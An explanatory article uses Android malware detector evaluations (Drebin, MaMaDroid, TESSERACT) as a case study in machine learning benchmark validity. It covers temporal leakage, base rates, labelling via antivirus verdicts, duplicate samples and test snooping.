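# Android Malware Detector Evaluations as a Case Study in Machine Learning Benchmark Validity

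## What does a malware detector's test score claim?

Android malware detectors classify apps as malicious or harmless. Malicious apps steal text messages and banking details, run up charges on premium-rate numbers or take control of the phone. Antivirus products traditionally looked for known signatures and followed hand-written rules. Since about 2012, researchers have also trained machine learning models on collections of malicious apps and harmless ones, which the field calls goodware. *The Illusion of Success* (Tegegn and Rubin, 2026) counts 158 papers in leading venues that propose machine learning detectors, and puts the typical reported F1 score at around 95%. The F1 score combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

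Many of those scores fell sharply once other researchers made the tests more like real use. The field is therefore a useful case study of a wider problem in machine learning, where a result on a benchmark (a standard test with known answers) may support much weaker conclusions than people draw from it. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) chose Android for *TESSERACT* because a huge public collection of dated apps exists and they could rebuild and rerun the published detectors.

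### What a detector works from

An app reaches the phone as an APK (Android Package Kit), a compressed archive. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning Solutions for Android Malware Detection*, describe its main contents:

- The manifest is a descriptor file with the app's package name, the permissions it requests and the hardware it needs.
- The dex files hold the compiled program code.
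- Native libraries hold further code, already in machine form.
- Resources are images, screen layouts, animations and the like.

Most detectors reduce this archive to features, which are properties that a program can record as numbers. One kind is a permission, such as SEND_SMS, which an app must request to send text messages. Another is an API call, where the app's code uses a function that Android provides, such as sendTextMessage(). A call graph has a point for every method in the code and an arrow wherever one method calls another. Of the 158 tools that Tegegn and Rubin surveyed, 52% use API calls, 46% use permissions and 18% use call graphs.

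About 82% of the tools get their features by static analysis, which examines an app without running it. This is fast, but it can miss disguised code and code that the app loads only while running. No single feature proves that an app is malicious. Many harmless apps send text messages, for example, so a detector has to learn which combinations of features are more common in malware.

### Drebin and MaMaDroid

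Two detectors are the field's usual points of comparison. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) built the older one, *Drebin*, to be light enough to run on a phone. It collects eight sets of text strings from each app. Four come from the manifest: hardware components, requested permissions, the names of the app's components, and the system messages it listens for (for instance, that the phone has finished starting up). The other four come from the code: API calls that need a permission, the permissions the app actually uses, API calls common in malware, and network addresses. The collected apps contain roughly 545,000 different strings. Drebin represents each app as a row of that many zeros and ones, with a one for each string the app contains.

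A linear support vector machine, a method that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary and the widest possible margin, then learns a weight *w* for every string. To judge an app *x*, Drebin adds up the weights of the strings *s* that the app contains:

f(x) = Σ w_s, over all strings s in x

If the total exceeds a chosen threshold, the app counts as malware. Because the decision depends on a sum, anyone can see which strings produced it. FakeInstaller is a malware family, a group of malicious apps descended from the same code or campaign, and its members send expensive text messages from inside repackaged copies of popular apps. The strings with the largest weights for this family were the call sendSMS (1.12), the permission SEND_SMS (0.84) and telephone hardware (0.57). For another family, GoldDream, the string with the second-largest weight was the address of a particular server,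 which is excellent evidence for that campaign but probably useless for detecting the next one.

Mariconti, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2017), in *MaMaDroid*, worried about a different kind of ageing. Android adds and drops API calls with each version, so a model that relies on specific calls needs frequent retraining. MaMaDroid extracts the app's call graph, follows it from every entry point and writes down the sequences of calls that the app could make. It then replaces each call with a coarser name, either its package (java.lang, say, one of 340 possibilities) or only its source (java, android, google and so on, 11 in all). Finally it counts how often each name follows each other name and turns the counts into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one:

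P_jk = O_jk / Σ_i O_ji

Here O_jk is the number of times that *k* comes directly after *j*, and P_jk is the resulting probability. With 340 packages, each app has 340 × 340 = 115,600 of these probabilities as its features. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the app. The idea is that the order of calls carries information. For example, any app with the right permission can record audio, but malware might do so only after checking which other apps are running.

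### Where the apps come from

Both systems need thousands of apps already labeled as malicious or harmless. Arp and colleagues collected 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones between August 2010 and October 2012, mostly from Google Play and the rest from Chinese and Russian app markets, forums and blogs. The malicious apps became a standard dataset, also called Drebin, which 37% of the surveyed tools use. *MH-1M* (Bragança, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025) still reports an F1 of 0.99 on data derived from it.

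The main alternative for researchers who want newer apps is AndroZoo, a University of Luxembourg archive that now holds 27,429,858 APKs, many of them versions of the same app. In December 2023, it held about 23.9 million files from 8.7 million apps, including 1,986 files for a test version of the Chrome browser (Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues, *AndroZoo*, 2024). A random sample of files can therefore contain near-copies unless researchers filter them out. The build dates inside the files are also often wrong, with about 8.7 million files dated 1980, decades before Android existed. The archive has since added Google Play's own upload dates.

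VirusShare, another popular repository, holds only malware, so its users must find goodware elsewhere. MaMaDroid's malware came from the Drebin dataset and VirusShare, while its goodware came from the 2013 PlayDrone collection and the top of the Google Play charts in March 2016. Even in AndroZoo, the two classes have different origins. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found that about 95% of AndroZoo's goodware appeared on Google Play, compared with about 30% of its malware. Much of the remaining malware came from the Chinese markets Anzhi and AppChina.

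### How an app gets its label

Researchers cannot analyse millions of apps by hand, so they look each one up on VirusTotal, a web service. It checks submissions with over 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. The service returns a list of verdicts and leaves the user to decide whether the file is malicious. An "undetected" entry means only that one scanner did not flag the file.

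So researchers count how many scanners flag an app. Pendlebury and colleagues treated an app with no detections as goodware and one with four or more as malware. Tegegn and Rubin required five detections for malware. Arp and colleagues required detections from two of ten scanners chosen in advance, then removed adware because it sits in "a twilight zone" between malware and harmless software. Other papers have used a threshold of one detection, or of half of all scanners.

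Apps that fall between the two cut-offs are greyware, and most studies discard them. Pendlebury and colleagues discarded about 13% of AndroZoo this way. Chow and colleagues calculated that a threshold of four discards over 56% of the AndroZoo apps that at least one scanner flags. Antivirus products disagree on these apps, so they are presumably among the harder ones to classify, and a detector in real use would have to classify them too.

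The count also changes over time. Salem (2020), in *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, had 100 apps from 2019 analysed by hand and compared the results with those of various counting rules over four months. He used a correlation score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Drebin's two-out-of-ten rule scored a little above 0.3 on August 30, almost 0 on September 13 and around 0.45 two weeks later, because the scan reports for the same apps had changed. Thresholds between three and six did best, though their scores also fluctuated.

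Some malware has no detections, so any of the rules above would label it goodware. In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 8,172 malicious apps from the published reports of security analysts, and some members of one family, Gigabud, had no detections. Harmless apps may also be labelled malware. When Mariconti and colleagues examined the malware that MaMaDroid had missed in one experiment, they found that 18% of it had no detections on VirusTotal, and they suspected that these were harmless apps that had ended up in VirusShare by mistake.

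### What the numbers count

To test a detector, researchers divide their labelled apps into a training set, from which the model learns, and a held-back test set. Arp and colleagues trained on a random two-thirds of the apps, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. Mariconti and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They shuffled the apps, split them into ten equal parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. In both methods, the model never trains on the files it is tested on, so it cannot score well by memorising them.

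Each test app then falls into one of four categories. Drebin detected 94% of malware and wrongly flagged 1% of goodware. At those rates, a collection the size of the one in the full Drebin study would give the following counts.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 5,226 true positives | 334 false negatives | 5,560 |
| Goodware | 1,235 false positives | 122,218 true negatives | 123,453 |

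Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 5,226 / (5,226 + 1,235) = 0.81. Recall is the share of malware that the detector catches: 5,226 / 5,560 = 0.94. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.87. Accuracy, the share of all apps classified correctly, would be 98.8%. Most papers prefer F1 because a program that called every app harmless would reach 95.7% accuracy without catching any malware.

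F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of harmless and malicious apps in the test. If the test had only 5,560 harmless apps, as many as there are malicious ones, the same detector, with the same 94% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, would raise about 56 false alarms instead of 1,235. Precision would rise to 0.99 and F1 to 0.96.

### From a score to a claim

MaMaDroid had an F1 score of 0.97 in one of its tests, on malware from 2013. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so neither can be below 0.94. A reader would naturally conclude that the tool will catch most new malware and raise few false alarms.

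How good that is depends on who uses the detector. Arp and colleagues considered a 1% false alarm rate acceptable because the average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, so a phone would have less than one false alarm on average. The same rate would be a serious burden for an app store, producing about 37,000 false alarms on the 3.72 million apps that Liu and colleagues give for Google Play.

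But the natural reading also needs several things to be true that the score itself cannot show:

- The labels are right, and leaving out the greyware did not make the test much easier.
- The test contains about as much malware as the detector will meet in use. This share is the base rate, and the estimates that Pendlebury and colleagues collected for Android run from 6% to 18.8%.
- The apps come from the same sort of places as the ones the tool will have to judge.
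- The detector learned only from apps that were available before the test apps appeared. A random split gives no such guarantee.
- The malware in the test is new in a sense that matters. When Arp and colleagues removed a whole family from the training data, Drebin had difficulty detecting it; with just ten examples put back, average detection rose by more than 25 percent.
- The detector responds to signs of malice, and not to something else that happens to differ between the two piles of apps.
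- Malware writers go on doing roughly what they did before.

Benchmark validity is the degree to which a test score supports the claim that people draw from it. The same score can be valid evidence that a detector separates two collections of apps but poor evidence that it will protect a phone next year. Pendlebury and colleagues, for example, got 0.97 from MaMaDroid in a test close to the setting of its original headline result, but 0.32 in one closer to real use.

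Most problems with these evaluations involve leakage, distribution shift or shortcuts. Leakage means training on information that would not be available when the system is deployed, such as the next year's malware. Distribution shift is a difference between the population a model was trained on and the one it is used on. A shortcut is a feature that separates the classes in a dataset but has nothing to do with the task. For example, if the malware and goodware were collected from different app markets, a detector could separate them by market.

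## How did a detector's score fall from 0.97 to 0.32 on a realistic test?

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury and colleagues tested published detectors rather than proposing a new one. They first confirmed that they could reproduce the original results, then changed the test conditions. They reimplemented Drebin from its description and ran MaMaDroid with its original code. They also counted some of their own earlier work among the papers with the faults they describe.

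### One dataset, several tests

They drew 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, dated from January 2014 to December 2016. Of these, 116,993 were goodware and 12,735 were malware, and malware made up between 8% and 12% of the apps in almost every month. They used a sample because extracting features from the whole archive could have taken up to three years on their three servers. They stopped at 2016 because AndroZoo lacked VirusTotal results for most later apps, and because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

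In the test closest to real use, each detector learned from the 2014 apps and then classified those from 2015 and 2016 without any updates. The other tests differed from it in ways common in published research. The table gives the F1 scores when the training and test sets had the same share of malware.

| Test design | Drebin, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | Drebin, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
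|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Detecting apps from the past | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Malware and goodware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

MaMaDroid's best published score, 0.99, came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. On the new dataset, it scored 0.97 in cross-validation with 90% malware. Cutting the share of malware to 10% lowered the score to 0.83, and training only on apps older than the test apps lowered it to 0.32. Drebin's original test used mostly harmless apps, so its comparable starting score is 0.91, which fell to 0.58.

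Roughly 7,200 of the about 72,000 apps from 2015 and 2016 were malicious. MaMaDroid missed 5,689 of these and raised only 274 false alarms, while Drebin missed 3,851 and raised 965. Most of the errors were missed malware, so someone running either detector would have had few signs that anything was wrong.

The drop in MaMaDroid's score can't be divided into fixed shares for the unrealistic mix and the random split, because the two errors interact. Correcting the mix first lowers the score by 0.14, and imposing time order then lowers it by another 0.51. In the reverse order, imposing time order lowers the score only from 0.97 to 0.96, and correcting the mix then lowers it to 0.32.

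The 0.96 needs explaining, because the detector was of the same kind and the malware had changed just as much. A program that calls every app malicious gets an F1 of 0.95 when 90% of the test apps are malware, since its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 1. When 10% are malware, it gets 0.18. In the 90% column, Drebin's time-ordered score is 0.94 and MaMaDroid's is 0.96, so neither is much better than this program.

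The share of malware in the training data also affects the score. A detector trained on 90% malware tends to label apps as malware, which is nearly always right when 90% of the test apps are malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on 10% malware and tested it on 90%, it scored 0.33 on the time-ordered test. It missed about four out of five malicious apps, so its score would have been low even with perfect precision.

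### How a random split lets a detector learn from the future

Suppose a criminal group releases a new malware family in March 2016 and researchers collect 100 of its apps. Cross-validation divides these at random among ten parts, then tests the detector on each part after training it on the other nine. When the detector classifies one of the apps, it has therefore already trained on about 90 others from the same family. A detector that a company had trained before March 2016 would have trained on none of them. This makes a large difference, because a few examples of a family were enough to make Drebin much better at finding the rest.

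This is temporal leakage, and keeping the test files out of training does not prevent it. The leakage is not limited to malware families, because Android versions, code libraries and developers' habits also change over time, and a random split trains the detector on samples from every month it will be tested on.

Cross-validation estimates how well a detector would do on apps from the same population as its training apps. Machine learning researchers use it routinely, and for some problems it is reasonable to assume that new data will come from the same population. That assumption fails for malware because malware writers benefit from making each new version look different. Researchers call this gradual distribution shift "concept drift."

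When tested on apps older than their training data, Drebin scored 0.76 and MaMaDroid 0.49, between their scores on the random and time-ordered tests. An antivirus company may have good reason to run this test, because old malware still circulates and a new model should catch it. But it is a poor measure of how well a detector handles new threats, since a model trained on later versions of a malware family will probably recognise the earlier ones.

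### Telling apps apart by their age

The third row of the table shows a different mistake. The test malware is newer than the training malware, as it should be, but the goodware comes from a different period than the malware. MaMaDroid's original tests had this fault because its malware and goodware collections did not cover the same years.

A call that Android introduced in 2015 cannot appear in an app from 2013. If the malware is old and the goodware is new, a recent call is strong evidence that an app is harmless, so a detector can score well by estimating the app's age. This shortcut fails on new malware. In the 2019 experiments, MaMaDroid scored 0.65 when the malware and goodware came from different periods and 0.32 when they came from the same period. Drebin scored 0.77 and 0.58.

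Mismatched periods can also lower a score. In 2024, Pendlebury and colleagues repeated the test in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, using apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin scored 0.30 with mismatched periods and 0.47 with matched ones. A reader who knows only the score therefore cannot tell whether a mismatch has raised or lowered it.

### Three conditions for a realistic test

Pendlebury and colleagues derived three constraints from these experiments. In a set of labelled apps, each app s has a date, time(s). Tr is the part of the set used for training, and Ts is the part used for testing.

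- Training comes before testing: time(s_i) < time(s_j) for every app s_i in Tr and every app s_j in Ts.
- Malware and goodware come from the same period. The researcher divides the test period into slots of length Δ, such as a month. In each slot, every app s_k of either class must satisfy t_min ≤ time(s_k) ≤ t_max, where the limits are the earliest and latest dates in the slot.
- The test contains a realistic share of malware: δ ≃ σ̂, where δ is the average share of malware in the test and σ̂ is the estimated share in the wild.

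Other researchers had already proposed the rule about training before testing, but the other two rules were new. The formula for the second rule is a little loose, since any group of apps lies between its own earliest and latest dates. Still, the wording makes it clear enough that both classes have to cover the same period.

The rules don't fix the share of malware in the training set, so a detector's builders can choose any mix, even though they can't choose what the detector will meet in use. More malware in training moves the boundary between the classes towards the goodware, so the detector catches more malware but also raises more false alarms. Pendlebury and colleagues wrote a procedure for choosing the mix without using the test apps. It trains the detector on the first eight months of the training year, with the share of malware rising in steps of five percentage points from 10% to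 50%, and keeps the mix that does best on the last four months within a limit on errors.

For MaMaDroid, the procedure chose a training set with 50% malware. Missed malicious apps fell from 5,689 to 2,689, false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160, and the score rose from 0.32 to 0.53. Some of the original drop therefore came from a training mix that made the detector flag too few apps, and not only from changes in malware. Drebin's score rose much less, from 0.58 to 0.62. Raising the share of malware further lowers the score. Even in cross-validation, MaMaDroid scored only 0.32 when it trained on 90% malware and the test set contained 10%, because false alarms outnumbered correct detections.

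### Area Under Time

A single F1 score for two years of test apps gives no idea of whether the detector failed at once or slowly. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore computed F1 separately for each month and summarised the curve with a measure they named Area Under Time, or AUT:

AUT(f, N) = 1 / (N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the score (F1, precision or recall) in test month k, and N is the number of months. The formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring months, then averages the results. A detector that made no mistakes would get 1.

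Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.9 in the first month, then 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 in the next three. The averages for each pair of neighbouring months are 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5, and the mean of those three averages is the AUT, 0.65.

Over the 24 test months, AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid, and 0.64 for a neural network, later known as DeepDrebin, that used Drebin's features. MaMaDroid had the highest published score of the three, and its coarse names for API calls were supposed to help it stay accurate over time. Pendlebury and colleagues suspected that the relations between calls it had learned from the 2014 apps quickly went out of date, but they did not test this.

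Like any average, AUT can hide a decline. A detector that scores 0.65 every month gets the same AUT as the one in the example, which is nearly useless by the end. The extended version therefore allows AUT over shorter windows. Drebin's AUT was 0.50 over four years, but year by year it was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, and over the last three months it was 0.14. DeepDrebin also lost its lead over the four years, with an AUT of 0.49.

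The starting year also affects the score. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next, for each year from 2014 to 2017 in the same dataset. Drebin's AUT was 0.63 when it trained on 2016 and 0.80 when it trained on 2017. MalScan, which uses call graphs, ranged from 0.42 to 0.83. They call this variation "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over several successive splits, which were 0.72 and 0.06 for Drebin. A single split may use an easy year even if it is correctly ordered by time.

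### How rare malware changes the meaning of an alarm

As Drebin's counts showed, precision depends on the mix of apps in the test, which is the reason for the rule about a realistic share of malware. Let π be the share of malware among the apps, r the recall and a the false alarm rate. Out of all apps, the detector correctly flags a fraction πr and wrongly flags a fraction (1 − π)a, so:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

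Take a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, and give it 100,000 apps.

| Share of malware | Malicious apps | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The detector is equally good in every row, but when one app in a thousand is malicious, more than nine in ten of its alarms are false, and anyone who had to check them by hand would probably stop checking.

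A real detector may lose more between the first two rows than this one does. When Tegegn and Rubin moved from tests that were half malware to tests that were one-tenth malware, F1 fell by 19.7% on average. The loss is larger for detectors with higher false alarm rates because they wrongly flag more of the added goodware.

### Is 10% the right share?

The 10% malware share in *TESSERACT* is itself a guess, a rough average of four estimates. Pendlebury and colleagues had figures of about 6% from an industry company's confidential emails, around 8% from a measurement study of alternative app markets, 6% to 10% from Google's security report for 2017, and 18.8% from AndroZoo's own records. The choice of 10% was also convenient, because a lower share would have left too few malicious apps per month for reliable statistics or required far more goodware than they could process.

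Later estimates for Google Play are much lower. In the crawl described in *Health State of Google's PlayStore*, a neural network classified about 2% of apps as malicious. That may be too high, for the reason shown in the last table. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of goodware would report about 1% malware in a store that had none. Chow and colleagues drew a uniform random sample of about 27,000 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023 and found 206 malicious ones, or less than 0.8%. They required only two antivirus detections to label an app malware, a looser standard than the four in *TESSERACT*.

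Drebin caught about 47% of the malware in the time-ordered test and wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the goodware. If those rates held at 0.8% malware, about one in five flagged apps would be malware, and Drebin's F1 would be about 0.28 instead of 0.58. Chow and colleagues measured a similar effect directly. Drebin's average AUT was 0.09 in their uniform sample and 0.43 when they raised the share of malware to 10%. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the malware share, because the uniform sample had only 206 malicious apps over three years, which also left the detectors very little to learn from.

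Part of the disagreement is about which apps to count. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) also puts malware at about 10% of apps, but adds that the figure depends heavily on the market. The share of apps in a catalogue also differs from the share of installations, since people install some apps millions of times and others hardly at all. NDTV reported on a study of 12 million Android devices in which the Play store accounted for 87.2% of all app downloads and 67.5% of malicious installs, even though it had the lowest rate of malicious installs among the sources studied. An app store screening new uploads, a phone scanner and an antivirus company sorting suspicious files would each need a different σ̂.

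The extended version warns that 10% malware is not a universal benchmark and that researchers should reassess the figure regularly. Chow and colleagues agree that it may be out of date, but keep it "for lack of a better source" so that datasets remain comparable. The figure is still the convention, and *More Is Never Less* (2026), which tests defences against malware writers who add harmless content to their apps, uses nine harmless apps for each malicious one. It trains on apps from 2021 and reports results for July 2022 to December 2024.

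There is a reasonable case for the convention, since 10% is far closer to any of these estimates than 50% or 90% is, and a common figure makes some comparisons possible. But readers are misled when they take the resulting F1 as a forecast. Recall and the false alarm rate transfer better to other settings, because a reader who has both can put them into the formula with whatever share of malware applies, provided that the apps of each class resemble those in the test.

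### Putting the apps in order

A time-ordered split depends on accurate dates. *TESSERACT* used the date stored with an app's compiled code. Pendlebury and colleagues checked this date for 25,000 apps against the date VirusTotal first recorded each app, and the two always matched within the period of the study.

This does not work for newer apps. According to Chow and colleagues, Android development tools released after 2016 remove the date by default, and attackers can easily change it. A false early date is the more dangerous error because it can move new malware into the training set, bringing back the leakage that the split was supposed to prevent. They recommend using the date on which Google Play received the app. The date of first submission to VirusTotal was a poor substitute, since for apps from 2021 to 2023 it followed the order of publication only slightly better than random dates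 did.

Old malware families reappear in later years even when apps are dated correctly. Chow and colleagues built a dataset of 2014 to 2018 apps from AndroZoo twice, once from the collection as it stood in 2025 and once using only the apps available in 2019. In the 2025 version, more of the malware from the dataset's last two years belonged to families already present in 2014. Two researchers could therefore follow the same procedure in different years and get tests of different difficulty.

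Windows malware has no central app store to supply a date. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, examined nearly 2.9 million Windows programs and found that the compilation dates inside them often disagreed with the dates on which VirusTotal first received them. These mismatches were about as common in harmless programs as in malicious ones, so tampering is not the only cause. They then trained models to estimate the date of first submission from the file itself. The errors were as long as a substantial part of the collection period, and none of the methods sorted the files by date well enough to be useful. Researchers without access to VirusTotal's records therefore cannot yet rely on predicted dates instead.

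### What retraining recovers

So far the detectors had been trained once and then run for years without updates. Companies usually update theirs, so an obvious objection to *TESSERACT* is that it measures performance in an unusual situation. The extended version addresses this objection most fully. Pendlebury and colleagues used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, training the detectors on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from the next 48 months. They left out MaMaDroid because of its weak results in the earlier study. In cross-validation, Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84.

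They then compared several ways of keeping the detectors current. In the most laborious, people label every new app each month and retrain the detector on all of them. In active learning, people label only the apps whose classification is least certain. If the detector gives each app a probability of being malicious, these are the apps with probabilities closest to one half.

| Updating method | Apps to label over 48 months | Drebin, AUT | DeepDrebin, AUT |
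|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% of apps each month | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All apps | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps recovers nearly half of what full retraining recovers. The paper cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the 1%, or 1,993 apps, would take 25 days of work spread over four years. Labelling all 201,490 would take nearly seven years, longer than the period in which they appeared. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore treat full retraining as an upper bound.

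This result may be too favorable to the detector, because the experiment gives it the correct label for each app within a month. *TESSERACT* took its labels from antivirus verdicts that had had a year or more to settle. A company retraining in March would have only the verdicts available in March, when some of February's malware would still be labeled harmless. The tests keep the apps in chronological order, but arguably still use labels that would not have been available at the time.

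Another option is to let the detector quarantine apps it is uncertain about for a person to examine later, so that the score covers only the rest. This raised Drebin's four-year AUT from 0.50 to 0.54, with 29,391 apps quarantined. DeepDrebin reached 0.61 with 35,127 apps quarantined. Training on a better mix of malware and goodware cut Drebin's quarantine to 10,891 apps and raised its score to 0.56. These scores are not directly comparable with those for retraining because they exclude the hardest apps.

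The extended version also tested a detector for malicious PDFs, which had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks, and one for malicious Windows programs, which had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months. Both domains showed much less drift than Android, although ten weeks is too short to establish much about PDFs. A time-ordered test can therefore produce a high score when the population is stable, so the drop on Android reflects drift in Android malware as well as flawed testing.

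Newer work has found the same decay in other Android detectors. *McNdroid* (2026) trained models ranging from a linear support vector machine to transformers on apps from 2013, and F1 fell sharply on apps from later years. F1 still fell when the models combined features from the code, the call graph and the running app. *Moirae* (2026) trained detectors on apps from 2011 to 2016 and tested them on apps from 2017 to 2021. The F1 of one detector, DroidEvolver, fell from 0.92 in the first test year to 0.60 in the last.

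*Moirae* also proposes avoiding retraining by using AI agents that run an app, observe its behaviour and judge it without any training on labelled apps. Their accuracy stayed between roughly 87% and 92% over the five years, though recall fell to about 77% in 2021, partly because some malware does nothing suspicious while under observation. Their apparent large improvement on the older detectors may be partly due to the data used to train their underlying models, which should also predate the test apps. If those models were trained on text written after 2021, that text may have described the malware families in the test.

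## When does information from the test leak into training?

A time-ordered split keeps future malware out of training, but test information can still leak through other choices that shape the detector, such as which features it uses and how high a score triggers an alarm. Leakage occurs when training or any of these choices uses information that the detector's builders could not have had by the day it went into use.

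Distribution shift concerns the apps instead. If x stands for an app's features and y for its label, there is a shift when

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

Distribution shift is a difference between training and use in the share of apps with each combination of features and label. A company that trains on apps from 2014 will meet new malware families in 2015 however careful it is, so it faces shift without leakage. Leakage can occur even if malware never changes, for example when the test set contains copies of the training apps.

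Leakage raises a detector's test score without improving its performance in use. Changes in apps over time lower its performance in use, but a random split hides this. Training on older apps and testing on newer ones both removes temporal leakage and exposes the effect of these changes, so the resulting drop in the score combines the two.

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, compared random and time-ordered splits on MOTIF, a collection of Windows malware. They drew each program as an image, with every byte as a shade of grey, and trained a neural network to name its malware family. With random splits, the network was right 45% of the time, and about 18% of the test images had a near-copy in the training set. With a time-ordered split, it was right 21% of the time, and 2.3% of the test images had a near-copy.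 Both kinds of split used the same number of programs from each family, so the choice of families does not explain the gap. The drop in accuracy reflects both the loss of near-copies and the change in malware over time, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Copies and relatives

The simplest case is an identical file in both the training and test sets. Researchers usually guard against this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and keeping one file per hash, as *McNdroid* does.

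Removing files with repeated hashes does not catch repackaged copies of an app. If someone changes only an app's signing certificate and version number, the file has a new hash, but its code is the same. MalNet-Tiny is a collection of 87,430 images made from the code of Android apps, and its creators had removed files with repeated hashes. Larson and Leach still found that 14.9% of its test images were identical, pixel for pixel, to a training image, and 36.2% were identical or nearly identical to one.

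They then grouped the identical and nearly identical images, kept one from each group and trained the network again. Its accuracy at naming the type of malware fell from 78.7% to 70.3%. The smaller training set might have caused this, so they also trained on every remaining image that had no near-copy in the test set, even if it duplicated another training image. This made the training sets up to 2.3 times larger, but accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the accuracy after deduplication on all five datasets. The original advantage therefore came from test images that had copies or near-copies in the training set.

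Copies do not always matter this much. In Malimg, an older collection of Windows malware images, about a third of the test images have a near-copy in training, yet removing the copies lowered accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.1%. Presumably its malware families are easy to tell apart even without the copies.

Whether two programs count as copies also depends on the detector's input. In MOTIF, 2.2% of the programs have a near-duplicate when they are represented by a standard list of features, compared with 19.7% when they are represented as images. Removing near-duplicates lowered the image classifier's score by about ten points but did not lower the feature-based classifier's score.

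A new member of a known family is a harder case, because its code is different but related. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, count related cases in the training and test sets as leakage unless the claim is about a population whose cases are related in the same way. By this rule, whether the new member counts as leakage depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. If ten members of a family were known before the detector's release and the eleventh came later, its builders really had access to the ten. The test is then fair evidence that the detector will catch new members of known families, but poor evidence that it will catch new kinds of malware. To support that second claim, the researcher has to keep each family entirely on one side of the split.

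### Choices made with the test apps in view

Leakage can also happen when the training and test sets share no apps. Researchers often cut a long list of features, such as Drebin's 545,000 strings, to the few thousand that best separate malware from goodware. Suppose 1,000 strings look equally useful in the training apps, but only 300 of them still mark malware in the test apps. A researcher who selects features using both sets will keep mostly those 300. Even if the detector then trains only on the training apps, its features were chosen using information that would not have been available when it was released.

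Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) call this leakage "test snooping" in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They also apply the term to steps that use no labels, such as giving more weight to strings that are rare across the whole dataset. That probably does less harm, but it still gives the detector information about which strings will be common later.

Information from the test can also leak through the choice of alarm threshold. A researcher can try many thresholds on the test apps and report the one with the best F1. A single threshold carries little information, but a detector's scores for malware change as malware changes, so the best threshold for this year's apps may be far from the best one for next year's. A company has to choose its threshold without seeing next year's apps. Unlike most leakage, this can be fixed completely and easily, by choosing the threshold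 on a validation set that shares no apps with the training or test sets.

Someone who has read ten years of papers on a famous dataset such as Drebin already knows which features and methods work on it, and no way of splitting the data can remove that knowledge. Arp, Quiring and colleagues therefore recommend adding experiments on newer data. They looked for all these kinds of snooping in 30 machine learning papers from leading security conferences and found at least some in 73% of them.

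### Labels from later scans and apps left out

Even when every training app predates the test apps, the training labels can leak later information. *TESSERACT*, for example, uses antivirus verdicts collected after they had settled. Late verdicts are useful for the test set, where labels should be as accurate as possible, but using them for training is leakage. A faithful test would train on the verdicts available at the time and grade with the latest ones.

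How much the better labels help is unclear. Arp, Quiring and colleagues flipped 9.7% of the labels in the Drebin training data at random, and F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.73. An automatic method for cleaning labels raised it back to 0.93. Label quality can therefore matter a great deal, but the errors in early verdicts are not random. They are mostly missed malware, which could hurt a detector more or less than random errors do.

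The hardest case to classify is the removal of greyware, the apps on which antivirus products disagree. Nothing from the test reaches training, so a strict reading of the definition would treat the removal as a difference between the apps in the test and the apps in actual use. Arp, Quiring and colleagues nevertheless count it as a form of snooping, because the researcher filters the apps with information that a deployed detector would not have. Kapoor and Narayanan also call this kind of filtering leakage, and cite a study on predicting autism that left out borderline cases. Those cases are often the hardest to diagnose, so excluding them probably made the model look better than it was.

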